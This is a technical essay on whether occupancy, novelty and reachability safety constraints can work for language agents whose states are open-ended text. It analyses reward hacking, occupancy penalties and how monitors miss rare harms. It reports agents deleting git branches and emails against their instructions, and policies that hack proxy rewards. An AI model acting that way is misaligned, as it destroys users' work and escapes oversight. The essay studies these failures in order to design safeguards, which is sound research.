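# Can visitation-based safety methods work for language agents whose states are open-ended text?

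## The three safety ideas and the states they assume

Visitation-based safety methods control an AI agent through the states it enters, where a state is a description of the agent's situation at one moment. Some keep the agent visiting each state about as often as a trusted agent would. Others stop the agent when it reaches an unfamiliar state, or keep it out of situations it cannot undo. Researchers developed these methods mostly for robots, simulators and games, where a state can be a square on a grid or a short list of sensor readings. In a language agent, a large language model chooses actions, such as running a command or searching the web, and reads the results as text. The agent's situation consists of text, files and tool results, and almost never repeats exactly. Whether the methods work for language agents depends largely on how the state is defined.

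### Markov decision processes and occupancy

The common mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function scores each state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language agent, the policy is in practice the language model.

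A policy visits some states often and others rarely, and the occupancy measure records that pattern. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it for a policy π, a state s and an action a as a discounted count of visits, averaged over many runs. Written out step by step, it is

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\big(P_0 + \gamma P_1 + \gamma^2 P_2 + \gamma^3 P_3 + \cdots\big)$$

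Here P₀ is the probability that an agent following π is in s and takes a at the first step, P₁ is the same probability at the next step, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The factor 1−γ makes the values for all state-action pairs sum to one. Summing over actions gives the discounted share of time the agent spends in each state. State density is a broader term for how much probability a policy's visits put on or near a given state.

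Suppose a coding agent has three states and spends 70% of its steps editing, 25% testing and 5% deploying. Without discounting, these shares are the state occupancies. If a run has 14 editing steps, then 5 testing steps and then one deployment, discounting with γ = 0.99 changes the occupancies to 72.1%, 23.4% and 4.5%, with the weights rescaled to sum to 1 over the 20 steps. With γ = 0.9, they become 87.8%, 10.7% and 1.5%. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the discounted measure as lying between the system's initial and long-term behaviour, with a lower γ moving it closer to the initial behaviour.

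This matters for safety because a safety rule can be a sum over occupancies. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the usual form, which multiplies each occupancy by a cost and requires the sum to stay below a limit. If deploying costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the agent above has a cost of 0.05 without discounting, which exceeds a limit of 0.02. With γ = 0.9, the same behaviour has a cost of 0.015, which is within the limit. Discounting can hide harmful steps that come late in a run, as deployments tend to, because it gives later steps less weight.

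### Three ways to limit visits

An occupancy limit keeps the agent's visits close to those of a base policy, which is a trusted or familiar reference policy. Suppose the base policy spends 74% of its steps editing, 25% testing and 1% deploying. The density ratio, which is the agent's density divided by the base policy's, is then 5 for deploying (5% / 1%) and about 0.95 for editing (70% / 74%), so a penalty on high ratios falls almost entirely on deploying. Laidlaw and colleagues use such a penalty against reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a stand-in for the designer's goal and badly on the goal itself. In their traffic simulator, cars trained to raise average speed learned to block the highway on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. Their simulation of diabetes patients shows why comparing actions is not enough. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step makes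 nearly the same choices as the base policy, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward, provided the agent never enters a state-action pair that the base policy never enters. *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Chen and Fan, 2021) sets limits directly on state density, without a base policy.

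A novelty limit checks each state separately and stops, penalises or escalates when the state is too unlike those in the reference data. An early version appears in *MOReL* (2020), a method for learning from a fixed set of recorded experience. It trains a model of the environment, marks state-action pairs as unknown where that model is inaccurate, and sends the agent from any unknown pair into an artificial HALT state with a penalty and no exit. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) replaces the halt with a question to a mentor, which the agent asks when the current state is far from the states it already knows. The paper proves that, under standard assumptions, the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of questions both go to zero over time, even when some mistakes are permanent.

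A reachability constraint concerns which states the agent could still reach. It can keep bad states out of reach or keep options open, for instance by penalising an agent for states it can no longer get back to. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that a badly chosen action may trap an agent in states it cannot leave. Occupancy can miss how close an agent is to a bad state. An agent may be one command away from disaster at every step of a thousand runs and still have zero occupancy on the disaster. *SafetyDrift* (2026) applies reachability to language agents by computing the probability that a run will eventually reach a safety violation. Its states record only what data the agent has accessed, what capabilities it has used, and whether its actions are reversible.

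### How a language agent runs

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes the cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from the instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the machine and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and writes either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The program runs the command and appends the call and its output to the prompt. The model then reads the whole prompt again. Each new prompt therefore begins with the previous one, word for word.

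Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProgAgent*, write the growth as a sum. If H is the interaction history and a and o are the actions and observations, then after T turns

$$|H_T| = |H_0| + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(|a_t| + |o_{t+1}|\right)$$

The text cannot grow forever, since a model can read only so much at once. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the program compacts it, replacing the history with a much shorter list of items meant to stand for it. Other agents clear old tool results, or write notes to files and read them back later. In *Context engineering*, an Anthropic guide, He (2026) ran a research agent through eight long documents on the biology of ageing. Without compaction, the model's input peaked at 335,279 tokens (the word fragments that models process). With compaction, a summary of about 2,783 tokens replaced everything before it. He checked the summary for three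 central facts and three values from the appendix tables. It contained all of the facts but none of the values. He had picked those values expecting them to vanish, and this was a single run, so the result shows that compaction can lose details but not how often it does.

Three things in this cycle could each be called "the state". The environment state is the condition of the world the agent acts on, such as files, permissions and running processes, whether or not the agent sees it. An observation is the text the agent receives at one step. The transcript is the full sequence of observations and actions so far. After compaction, the model reads a shorter text in place of the transcript. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) expresses this text as a function of the history that may truncate, summarise or retrieve.

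Papers use the word "state" for nearly all of these. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), it means what the agent can access now, such as the contents of a web page. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), it means the task prompt plus the conversation history. *DeepAgent* (2025) also uses the history, but lets the agent replace it with a summary midway, so the state can shrink from one step to the next. Li and colleagues pair the environment state with the history. This is the most complete of these definitions, but no agent can observe such a state directly. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work in customer-management software, the agent sees the dialogue and the tool results but never the full underlying records.

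### A coding agent and a deleted branch

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass. The agent can read files, run commands and delete branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code in the version-control system git. It runs the test and sees a rounding error. It reads the relevant function, changes one line and reruns the test, which passes. Then it tidies up by deleting a branch called "rounding-old" from the team's server. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, one of the company's agents actually deleted remote git branches after misinterpreting an instruction, and an agent may also mistake a branch for its own.

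Suppose the same agent deletes a branch in two repositories. One server keeps a backup of the branch, but on the other, the branch was the only copy of a colleague's week of work. If the agent never checked, it sees the same line confirming the deletion in both cases. The two transcripts can then be identical even though the environment states differ in whether the work still exists. Transcripts also constantly differ when the code ends up identical, for example because a test takes 0.43 seconds in one run and 0.41 in another, or because the agent reads two files in a different order.

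All three ideas can help here, but each requires a usable description of the state. An occupancy limit penalizes the deletion heavily if the base policy almost never deletes branches while fixing tests. A novelty limit halts the agent or refers it to a human because the reference runs contain nothing similar. Under a reachability constraint, the deletion is a problem because no later command can restore the colleague's work.

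### What the three ideas need

The three safety ideas first need a test for whether two states are the same, or at least close. On a grid, the test is obvious. For text, Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) argue in *State-Centric Decision Process* that the environment provides no such test, because web pages and terminals emit text without defining what counts as a state. A state abstraction, which maps many detailed states to one simpler state, could supply the test, but they argue that the right map depends on the goal. Two histories may be equivalent for an agent that summarises a shop's website but not for one that has to pay at the checkout. A map detailed enough for every goal ends up close to the raw history. The argument is sound, but a safety monitor only has to separate harmful situations from harmless ones, not serve every goal. One fixed map might be enough for that, if somebody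 can specify the harms in advance.

They also need states to repeat often enough to estimate their frequencies. A thousand independent steps are enough to estimate the 5% spent deploying, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points (in practice it takes more, because steps within a run are not independent). A thousand complete transcripts will likely all be different, giving each a frequency of 0.1% and the next transcript a frequency of zero. A density ratio with that zero in the denominator is undefined. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) defines a language model's state as the prompt plus the text generated so far, and notes that the distribution of visits is never available exactly and has to be estimated from samples.

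A safety method can use similar states instead of exact repeats, but its guarantee weakens as the number of dimensions grows. Plaut and colleagues assume that an agent will probably never see the same state twice, and let it transfer knowledge between nearby states. Their bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is the number of dimensions of the space in which the agent measures distance. Ignoring constants, the bound on the average shortfall falls by a factor of about 32 over a million steps in one dimension, but by only about 7% in a hundred dimensions. This is a worst-case bound, and a real agent may do much better, but numerical representations of text often have hundreds of dimensions or more.

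Finally, the description has to contain what matters for harm. Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher, asked an agent to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. In a post quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, she reports that the size of her inbox triggered compaction of the agent's context, during which the agent lost her instruction. It kept issuing commands to clear out old mail while she told it to stop. A monitor that took the shortened context as the state would have had no record that the deletions were forbidden.

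This last need conflicts with the other two, because a coarser description makes states easier to match and count but leaves more out. If the only states are editing, testing and deploying, each gets plenty of visits, but none distinguishes deleting a colleague's branch from other work. A monitor built on these states would probably classify the deletion as editing, along with 70% of everything else the agent does.

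## Occupancy limits where states can be listed

In a simulator or a grid game, the designer decides what counts as a state, so researchers can count visits directly. Most measurements of occupancy limits come from such environments. Even there, a limit depends on a good base policy and an accurate density ratio, and sometimes no penalty setting gives the desired result.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues call the designer's stand-in reward a proxy. In their traffic simulator, the proxy (average speed) and the true reward (a short commute) are correlated under ordinary human driving, but not once cars block the on-ramps.

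A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. The two rewards may differ by any amount on other pairs. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for an r-correlated proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

The designer cannot compute r exactly because the true reward is unknown, but for a proxy learned from human ratings, a small prediction error guarantees a lower bound on r. If the mean squared error over the base policy's visits is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.8.

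### The guarantee and its proof

Theorem 5.1 of the same paper limits how much true reward a new policy can lose. Let Δ be the new policy's average reward minus the base policy's, divided by the standard deviation of that reward over the base policy's visits. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the two occupancy measures lie apart:

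$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}$$

Take the coding agent that spends 70% of its steps editing, 25% testing and 5% deploying, and let it now serve as the base policy. Training on a proxy moves the shares to 60%, 20% and 20%. If the rewards depend only on the state, the theorem also holds for state occupancies, and

$$\chi^2 = \frac{0.10^2}{0.70}+\frac{0.05^2}{0.25}+\frac{0.15^2}{0.05} \approx 0.014+0.010+0.450 = 0.474$$

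Deploying accounts for 95% of the total. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 0.5 standard deviations, the guaranteed true gain is (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.689) / 0.8, or about 0.11 standard deviations.

The guarantee weakens quickly when the base policy rarely visits a state. If the base policy had deployed in 0.5% of its steps and edited in 74.5%, χ² would be about 7.6, and the theorem would guarantee a true gain only if the proxy rose by more than 1.66 standard deviations. If the base policy never deployed, the theorem would not apply.

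The proof is short. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the base policy's visits, and call them Z for the true reward and Z̃ for the proxy. Let W = Z̃ − rZ, which is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain. Its variance under the base policy is 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². When the policy changes, the average of W changes by

$$\sum_{s,a}(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{base}})\,W=\sum_{s,a}\big(\sqrt{\mu_{\text{base}}}\;W\big)\cdot\frac{\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\mu_{\text{base}}}}$$

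By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. Here those sums are the variance of W, which is 1 − r², and χ². So the proxy gain minus r times the true gain is at most √((1−r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

Cauchy-Schwarz also limits the proxy gain to √χ², which is 0.69 in the example. The guarantee is therefore positive only for proxy gains between 0.41 and 0.69, and it never exceeds 0.34. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives the exact worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation. In the example, this worst case is a gain of 0.116, compared with 0.108 from Theorem 5.1, so the simpler bound is only slightly looser here.

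### Why penalties on actions give no such guarantee

Developers who train chatbots on human feedback usually penalise a different quantity, the divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in the states the new policy visits. Theorem A.5 of Laidlaw and colleagues rules out a similar guarantee for almost any penalty of this kind. For every r between 0 and 1, and for a very broad family of ways to measure and scale the divergence, there is an environment where some policy beats the base policy on the penalised proxy but earns less true reward.

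Their construction has four states. The true and proxy rewards are both +1 in A and both −1 in B, and the agent never leaves either state. In C the true reward is +1 and the proxy reward is −1, while in D the true reward is −1 and the proxy reward is +1. An agent in C can move to D but can't return. Suppose r is 0.8 and the discount factor is 0.99. At each step, the base policy moves from C to D with a probability of 1%, and the new policy does so with a probability of 2%.

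This small change in behaviour has a large effect on where the agent spends its time. The base policy splits its time evenly between C and D, while the new one spends about twice as long in D as in C. The true reward falls by 0.033 standard deviations and the proxy rises by the same amount. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard penalty on actions, is only 0.00013. A designer would need to give it a weight above 250 to cancel the proxy gain, and even that weight would be too small if the discount factor were closer to 1. The occupancy penalty in Theorem 5.1 is about 0.063, which already exceeds the proxy gain.

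### How ORPO works

Occupancies can't be read directly from a neural network, so the paper's algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), estimates them from runs. Each round starts with one batch of runs from the current policy and one from the base policy. A second network, the discriminator, learns to classify state-action pairs by batch. The optimal discriminator outputs the logarithm of the density ratio. Subtracting one from the ratio and averaging the result over the current policy's visits gives χ².

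ORPO next replaces the proxy reward R̃ of each state-action pair with

$$R'(s,a)=\tilde R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\left(\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}-1\right),\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy over the base policy's visits. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy on these new rewards, and the next round begins with fresh runs, since the ratios have changed. For the coding agent at 60/20/20, each deployment would lose 2.6 standard deviations of proxy reward, while each editing step would gain 0.12 and each testing step 0.17.

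The researchers also tried the KL divergence between occupancies, which penalises the logarithm of the ratio instead of the ratio itself. A ratio of 4 then gives a penalty of 1.4 instead of 4, and a ratio of 400 gives 6 instead of 400. KL therefore puts a much smaller penalty on behaviour that the base policy almost never shows.

To keep training stable, ORPO caps the penalty on any one pair and drops the most extreme 1% of values at each end when it estimates χ². Without the cap, training failed with numerical errors. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller changed the results little. However, a capped penalty is finite even for pairs that the base policy never visits, whereas the theorem excludes those pairs.

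### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested four environments besides traffic. In the first, a policy sets lockdown levels during a pandemic, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. In the second, a glucose simulator, the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. In the third, a robot waters tomatoes in a small grid world, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. In the fourth, a chatbot test, a small reward model is the proxy for a much larger one.

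The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using chi-squared penalties and the best weight for each. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action penalty | State-action occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
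| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as action penalty | Not run |

The occupancy penalty's advantage is clearest in the glucose task, where it closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and the policy trained on the true reward. The action penalty stopped the hacking there but did not improve on the base policy (the KL version reached −73.4). In the pandemic simulator, the occupancy penalty closed only 11% of the gap, or 16% when it used states alone. The chatbot writes one answer to one prompt, so action and occupancy penalties are mathematically the same for it. In a separate comparison of its answers, the median win rate against the base policy was 52.8% with chi-squared and 51.5% with KL. One of the five KL runs hacked the reward and won only 11.9% of the time.

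These numbers come from the best weight for each method, which the researchers picked using the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that this is impossible in practice, when the true reward is unknown. The choice of weight matters a lot, since only three of the seven tried for the glucose occupancy penalty beat the base policy. The heaviest, equal to one standard deviation of the proxy, gave −113.3. A perfect optimiser would never do worse than the base policy with that weight, so the loss probably comes from errors in training or estimation.

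One likely source of error is the discriminator. Laidlaw and colleagues found that its output matched the exact log ratio well in the glucose environment. But Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with ORPO still entered some state-action pairs that the base policy never visits. They traced this to the small number of training updates the discriminator gets in each round, and more updates greatly reduced such visits. In the pandemic and glucose environments they detected no such visits under any method, though they caution that the discriminator may have missed rare events. They also prove a bound on the error of the estimated ratio. The part of the bound due to limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

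### Setting a cap for each state

*Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning* is an earlier approach that needs neither a base policy nor a correlation. For every state, the designer sets a minimum and a maximum density, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward within those limits:

$$\rho_{\min}(s)\;\le\;\rho^\pi(s)\;\le\;\rho_{\max}(s)\quad\text{for every state } s$$

Qin and colleagues enforce the limits with a penalty on each state, which starts at zero. After each round of training, the algorithm estimates the density of every state and raises the penalty for any state above its cap, in proportion to the excess. The next round subtracts the penalty from that state's reward. States below their minimum earn a bonus in the same way. If the coding agent is capped at deploying in 5% of its steps but deploys in 20%, a step size of 1 raises the penalty for deploying by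 0.15. The penalty keeps rising until deploying falls to 5% of steps.

When the states can be listed, the density estimate is a discounted count of visits. When the states are continuous, as with a motor's temperature and speed, the method uses a smoothing function to spread each visit over nearby states, which requires a meaningful distance between states.

The main test routes electric cars through Manhattan, on a map with 1,024 intersections and 137 charging stations. The cars have to avoid running low on energy, and each station has a cap on its density of cars. These goals conflict because longer charging makes the stations more crowded. The density method kept the stations within their caps, while three existing methods, which limit a total penalty instead, let some stations exceed theirs.

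The number of limits grows with the number of states. In a delivery problem that required vans to visit every service point often enough, the strictest setting took 4.3 seconds to solve with 10 points, 5.3 seconds with 20 and 154 seconds with 100. The policies also broke some limits early in training, so the method does not ensure safety during training.

A density cap works only if the designer already knows which states to limit and by how much. In the traffic simulator, the designer would have to think of blocked on-ramps before any policy had caused them. An occupancy limit takes its reference frequencies from the base policy, so it can penalise a trick that nobody foresaw. But it also penalises every useful thing that the base policy rarely does.

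### When no penalty weight works

This last problem can be serious. Laidlaw and colleagues show in Lemma A.3 that, for any correlation below 1, there are environments where some policy improves both rewards while staying within the states and actions that the base policy visits, yet the lower bound of Theorem 5.1 never rises above zero.

In one of the paper's examples, the base policy meets three situations equally often. Their true rewards are 1, −1 and 0, and their proxy rewards are 1, 0 and −1, which gives a correlation of 0.5. The agent can choose the first situation over the second, but it cannot avoid the third. If it always makes that choice, the true reward rises by 0.82 standard deviations and the proxy by 0.41. However, the theorem guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.60 standard deviations. An algorithm that maximises this bound would stay with the base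 policy.

Better mathematics would not solve this, because a designer who knows only the proxy and the correlation cannot tell this case from one where the true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. Those rewards have the same correlation with the proxy, but under them the same change of policy loses 0.41 standard deviations. Lemma A.4 shows that for every correlation there is also some environment where the bound can rise above zero, and where maximising it leads to the best policy for the true reward. The theory alone does not show which kind of environment is more common.

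*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) looked for reward hacking in four grid worlds. In Box Moving, a button gives a false bonus, and pressing it repeatedly moves a box the wrong way. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut goes unpunished when nobody is watching. In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every tomato look watered. In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch makes worthless rocks score highly.

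The researchers compared three policies in each world. The frozen policy learned in a version of the world without the loophole and then stopped learning. The hacking policy learned from the flawed reward, and the oracle learned from the true one. Each policy's score was its flawed reward J minus a weight λ times its divergence D from the frozen policy. The researchers tested whether any positive λ would rank the oracle above the other two.

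Two conditions must hold at once. The oracle beats the frozen policy only if λ is below (J_oracle − J_frozen) / D_oracle. If the hacking policy is further from the frozen policy than the oracle is, the oracle beats the hacking policy only if λ is above (J_hack − J_oracle) / (D_hack − D_oracle). The second inequality is reversed in the paper's appendix, apparently because of a typo. Suppose J is 10 for the frozen policy, 14 for the oracle and 30 for the hacking policy, and the divergence D is 2 for the oracle and 4 for the hacking policy. Then λ must be below 2 and above 8, which is impossible.

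The table shows the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable weight existed. Two methods turned each learned policy into a random one. "Softmax" gives better actions a higher probability, and "5% random" usually takes the best action but occasionally takes a random one.

| Policy type | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
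| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the sixteen combinations, no run had a suitable weight. The test was lenient in that each run could have its own weight, whereas a designer has to choose one in advance. But the results depend heavily on how the policies act at random. Changing this alone moves the chi-squared figure in Box Moving from 0% to 60%.

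The study ranked three finished policies rather than training ORPO, which might have found a fourth that improves on the frozen policy without matching the oracle. The penalty can also prevent hacking despite failing the test. A large enough weight ranks the frozen policy first whenever the other two differ from it, which is safe but brings no improvement. Opryshko and colleagues ran the comparison to support their own method, which rejects new experience if learning from it would lead to behaviour that the agent currently rates as worse. That method came close to the oracle in all four worlds, though in Tomato Watering it needed a model of the world that stayed accurate despite the bucket.

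The base policy may explain why ORPO did so well in its own tomato-watering test. Laidlaw and colleagues trained that policy on the true reward and then added a 10% chance of a random action, so it was already close to the best policy. The frozen policy in the later study had learned in a different version of the world. An occupancy limit is most useful when the base policy already does most of what the designer wants, even if unreliably.

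## Treating the whole transcript as the state

The most cautious definition of a language agent's state is the whole transcript, so two states are the same only if they match word for word. This avoids having to decide which differences matter. A transcript also records every action that led to it, so an agent can reach it in only one way, which makes occupancy much easier to calculate.

### From occupancies to actions

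Laidlaw and colleagues show in Lemma A.6 why the two penalties coincided for the chatbot. The occupancy of a prompt-answer pair is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the answer given that prompt. Both policies receive the same prompts, so the prompt probability cancels from the ratio of their occupancies, leaving only the ratio of their answer probabilities. The two penalties therefore coincide whether they use chi-squared, KL or any other measure from the same family.

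Lemma A.7 covers many steps, but only for the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the new policy's visits. It requires that the environment be deterministic, with one starting state and one possible result for each action, and that exactly one sequence of actions lead to each state. A model that writes text one token at a time meets both conditions if the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

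To see why the lemma holds, take a state s that an agent reaches through the actions a₀ to a₍t−1₎. A policy can be in s only at step t, and only if it chose every one of those actions. If it then takes action a = aₜ, the occupancy is

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t\prod_{i=0}^{t}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$$

The base policy's occupancy has the same form. Dividing one by the other cancels (1−γ)γᵗ, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

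$$\log\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}=\sum_{i=0}^{t}\log\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

Now average over the new policy's visits. In a given state sᵢ, the average of term i is the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities there, written Dᵢ. So

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\sum_{i=0}^{t}\mathbb{E}_\pi[D_i]$$

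A difference at step i stays in the transcript, so it counts at that step and at every later one. The weights γᵗ from step i onwards add up to γⁱ/(1−γ), which cancels the factor in front:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})=\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[D_i]$$

The right-hand side is the discounted sum of the action divergences. A developer can estimate it by sampling runs from the new policy and adding up the discounted log ratios. Both models output their action probabilities, so estimating it doesn't require a discriminator like the one ORPO trains.

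Theorem A.5, where a tiny action penalty went with a large shift in occupancy, does not contradict the lemma, because the theorem's four-state example fails the lemma's second condition. In that example, the agent can move from C to D at any step, and D is the same state whenever it arrives, so many action sequences lead to D. If each state recorded the whole history, the KL divergence between occupancies would be 0.013. That is exactly 100 times the action penalty of 0.00013, because the theorem's penalty is a time average with a factor of 1−γ, while the lemma uses a sum.

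### Tools that respond at random

A coding agent's tools are not deterministic, since even the reported duration of a test varies between runs. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) gets around this by assuming that software tasks are deterministic, which gives each tool result a probability of 1. The lemma doesn't need that assumption. Let P(oᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ) be the probability of a tool result after a given transcript and action. The occupancy becomes

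$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t\,P(s_0)\prod_{i=0}^{t}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}P(o_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i)$$

Both policies start from the same tasks and use the same tools, so every P appears in both occupancies and cancels from their ratio. The log ratio is therefore the same sum over actions as before, and the rest of the proof still holds, with averages now taken over tool results as well.

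A tool result can depend on files that the agent has never read. The probabilities still cancel, because after a given transcript the odds on what those files contain are the same whichever policy produced it. This requires the transcript to include everything the policy acts on. It must therefore contain any private notes the agent keeps and, if the program compacts the history, both the original text and the summary.

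*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same cancellation to train agents on pairs of better and worse runs. The method treats the history as the state and limits the divergence between occupancies. After the transition probabilities cancel, a weighted sum of action log ratios remains. Earlier actions get more weight because they are part of every later transcript. In a 20-step run with γ = 0.9, the weight is 1 for the first action, 0.26 for the eleventh and 0.015 for the last.

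Shi and colleagues' method beat standard preference training in eight of ten comparisons on simulated shopping, science and household tasks, mostly by small margins. These scores measure task success rather than safety. The method also corrects for the length of runs, so occupancy may not explain the gain. They also argue that an occupancy limit steers an agent back to the expert's states after a mistake. That can't happen when the state is the whole history, because the mistake stays in the history.

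Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two penalties to differ once developers train agents over many turns or with tools. With the KL divergence, adding turns or tools is not enough to make them differ. They differ only if different transcripts merge into one state, as different histories do in D.

The paper's claim is right for the chi-squared divergence, which it recommends. The two penalties then differ even when nothing merges, because chi-squared averages the ratio itself, and over many steps the ratios multiply instead of adding up. Since the difference comes from this compounding, we can learn little from it about what happens in the world.

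### Fifty harmless differences

Suppose an agent begins each of 50 steps with either "Let me check" or "I'll check". The base policy uses the first phrase 90% of the time, and the new policy uses the second 90% of the time. The KL divergence at each step is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9), or 1.76 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Over 50 steps without discounting, this adds up to 88 nats, even though the change in wording has no effect outside the transcript.

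Now suppose the new policy keeps the old phrasing, but at one step raises the probability of a destructive command from 0.01% to 1%. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old at that step is 0.01 ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.9999), or 0.036 nats. The table compares complete transcripts, again without discounting.

| Change in the policy | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Probability of the destructive command |
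|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the phrasing at 50 steps | 88 | 3 × 10⁴⁵ | Unchanged |
| Raise the command to 1% at one step | 0.036 | 0.98 | From 0.01% to 1% |
| Raise it to 1% at each of 50 steps | 1.8 | 7 × 10¹⁴ | From 0.5% to 39.5% over the run |
| Make it certain at one step | 9.2 | 9,999 | From 0.01% to 100% |

Reversing the phrasing increases the divergence about 2,400 times as much as making the destructive command a hundred times likelier, and almost ten times as much as making it certain. Any limit loose enough to allow the new phrasing therefore also allows the command to become certain. The problem is much worse with chi-squared divergence. Theorem 5.1 still holds with transcripts as states, but its lower bound is useless when the divergence is 10⁴⁵.

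This affects a penalty during training less than a fixed limit. Reversing the phrasing earns no reward, so training under a penalty will tend to leave it unchanged. But a monitor that compares two separately trained models will pick up every difference in style between them. The LessWrong post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests that KL penalties in general mostly keep individual sentences natural and do little to restrain long-term plans, so a model could write beautiful paragraphs that lead up to blatant reward hacking. The post gives no measurements, but the arithmetic above shows how that could happen.

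### What merging can hide

The obvious remedy is a state abstraction that treats the two phrasings as one. Merging can only shrink a divergence, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. Suppose two transcripts have probabilities p₁ and p₂ under the new policy, and q₁ and q₂ under the base policy. Merging them replaces two terms of the KL divergence with one, and

$$(p_1+p_2)\log\frac{p_1+p_2}{q_1+q_2}\;\le\;p_1\log\frac{p_1}{q_1}+p_2\log\frac{p_2}{q_2}$$

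The two sides are equal only if p₁/q₁ = p₂/q₂. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) proves more generally that the divergence between whole trajectories is at least as large as that between the states or state-action pairs they contain. The gap is the average divergence within the merged groups. For the two phrasings, merging removes all 88 nats. In the four-state example, merging the histories reduces the divergence from 0.013 to 0.006.

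Merging is safe if harm depends only on the abstract state. The same inequality then limits how likely the harm can become. If its probability is q under the base policy and p under the new one, then

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\;D_{\text{KL}}$$

where the right-hand side is the divergence between abstract states. For a harm with a base probability of 0.01%, a limit of 0.036 nats keeps the new probability at or below 1%. To keep it from more than doubling, the limit would have to be about 0.00004 nats. So even a good abstraction needs a very tight limit when the harm is rare.

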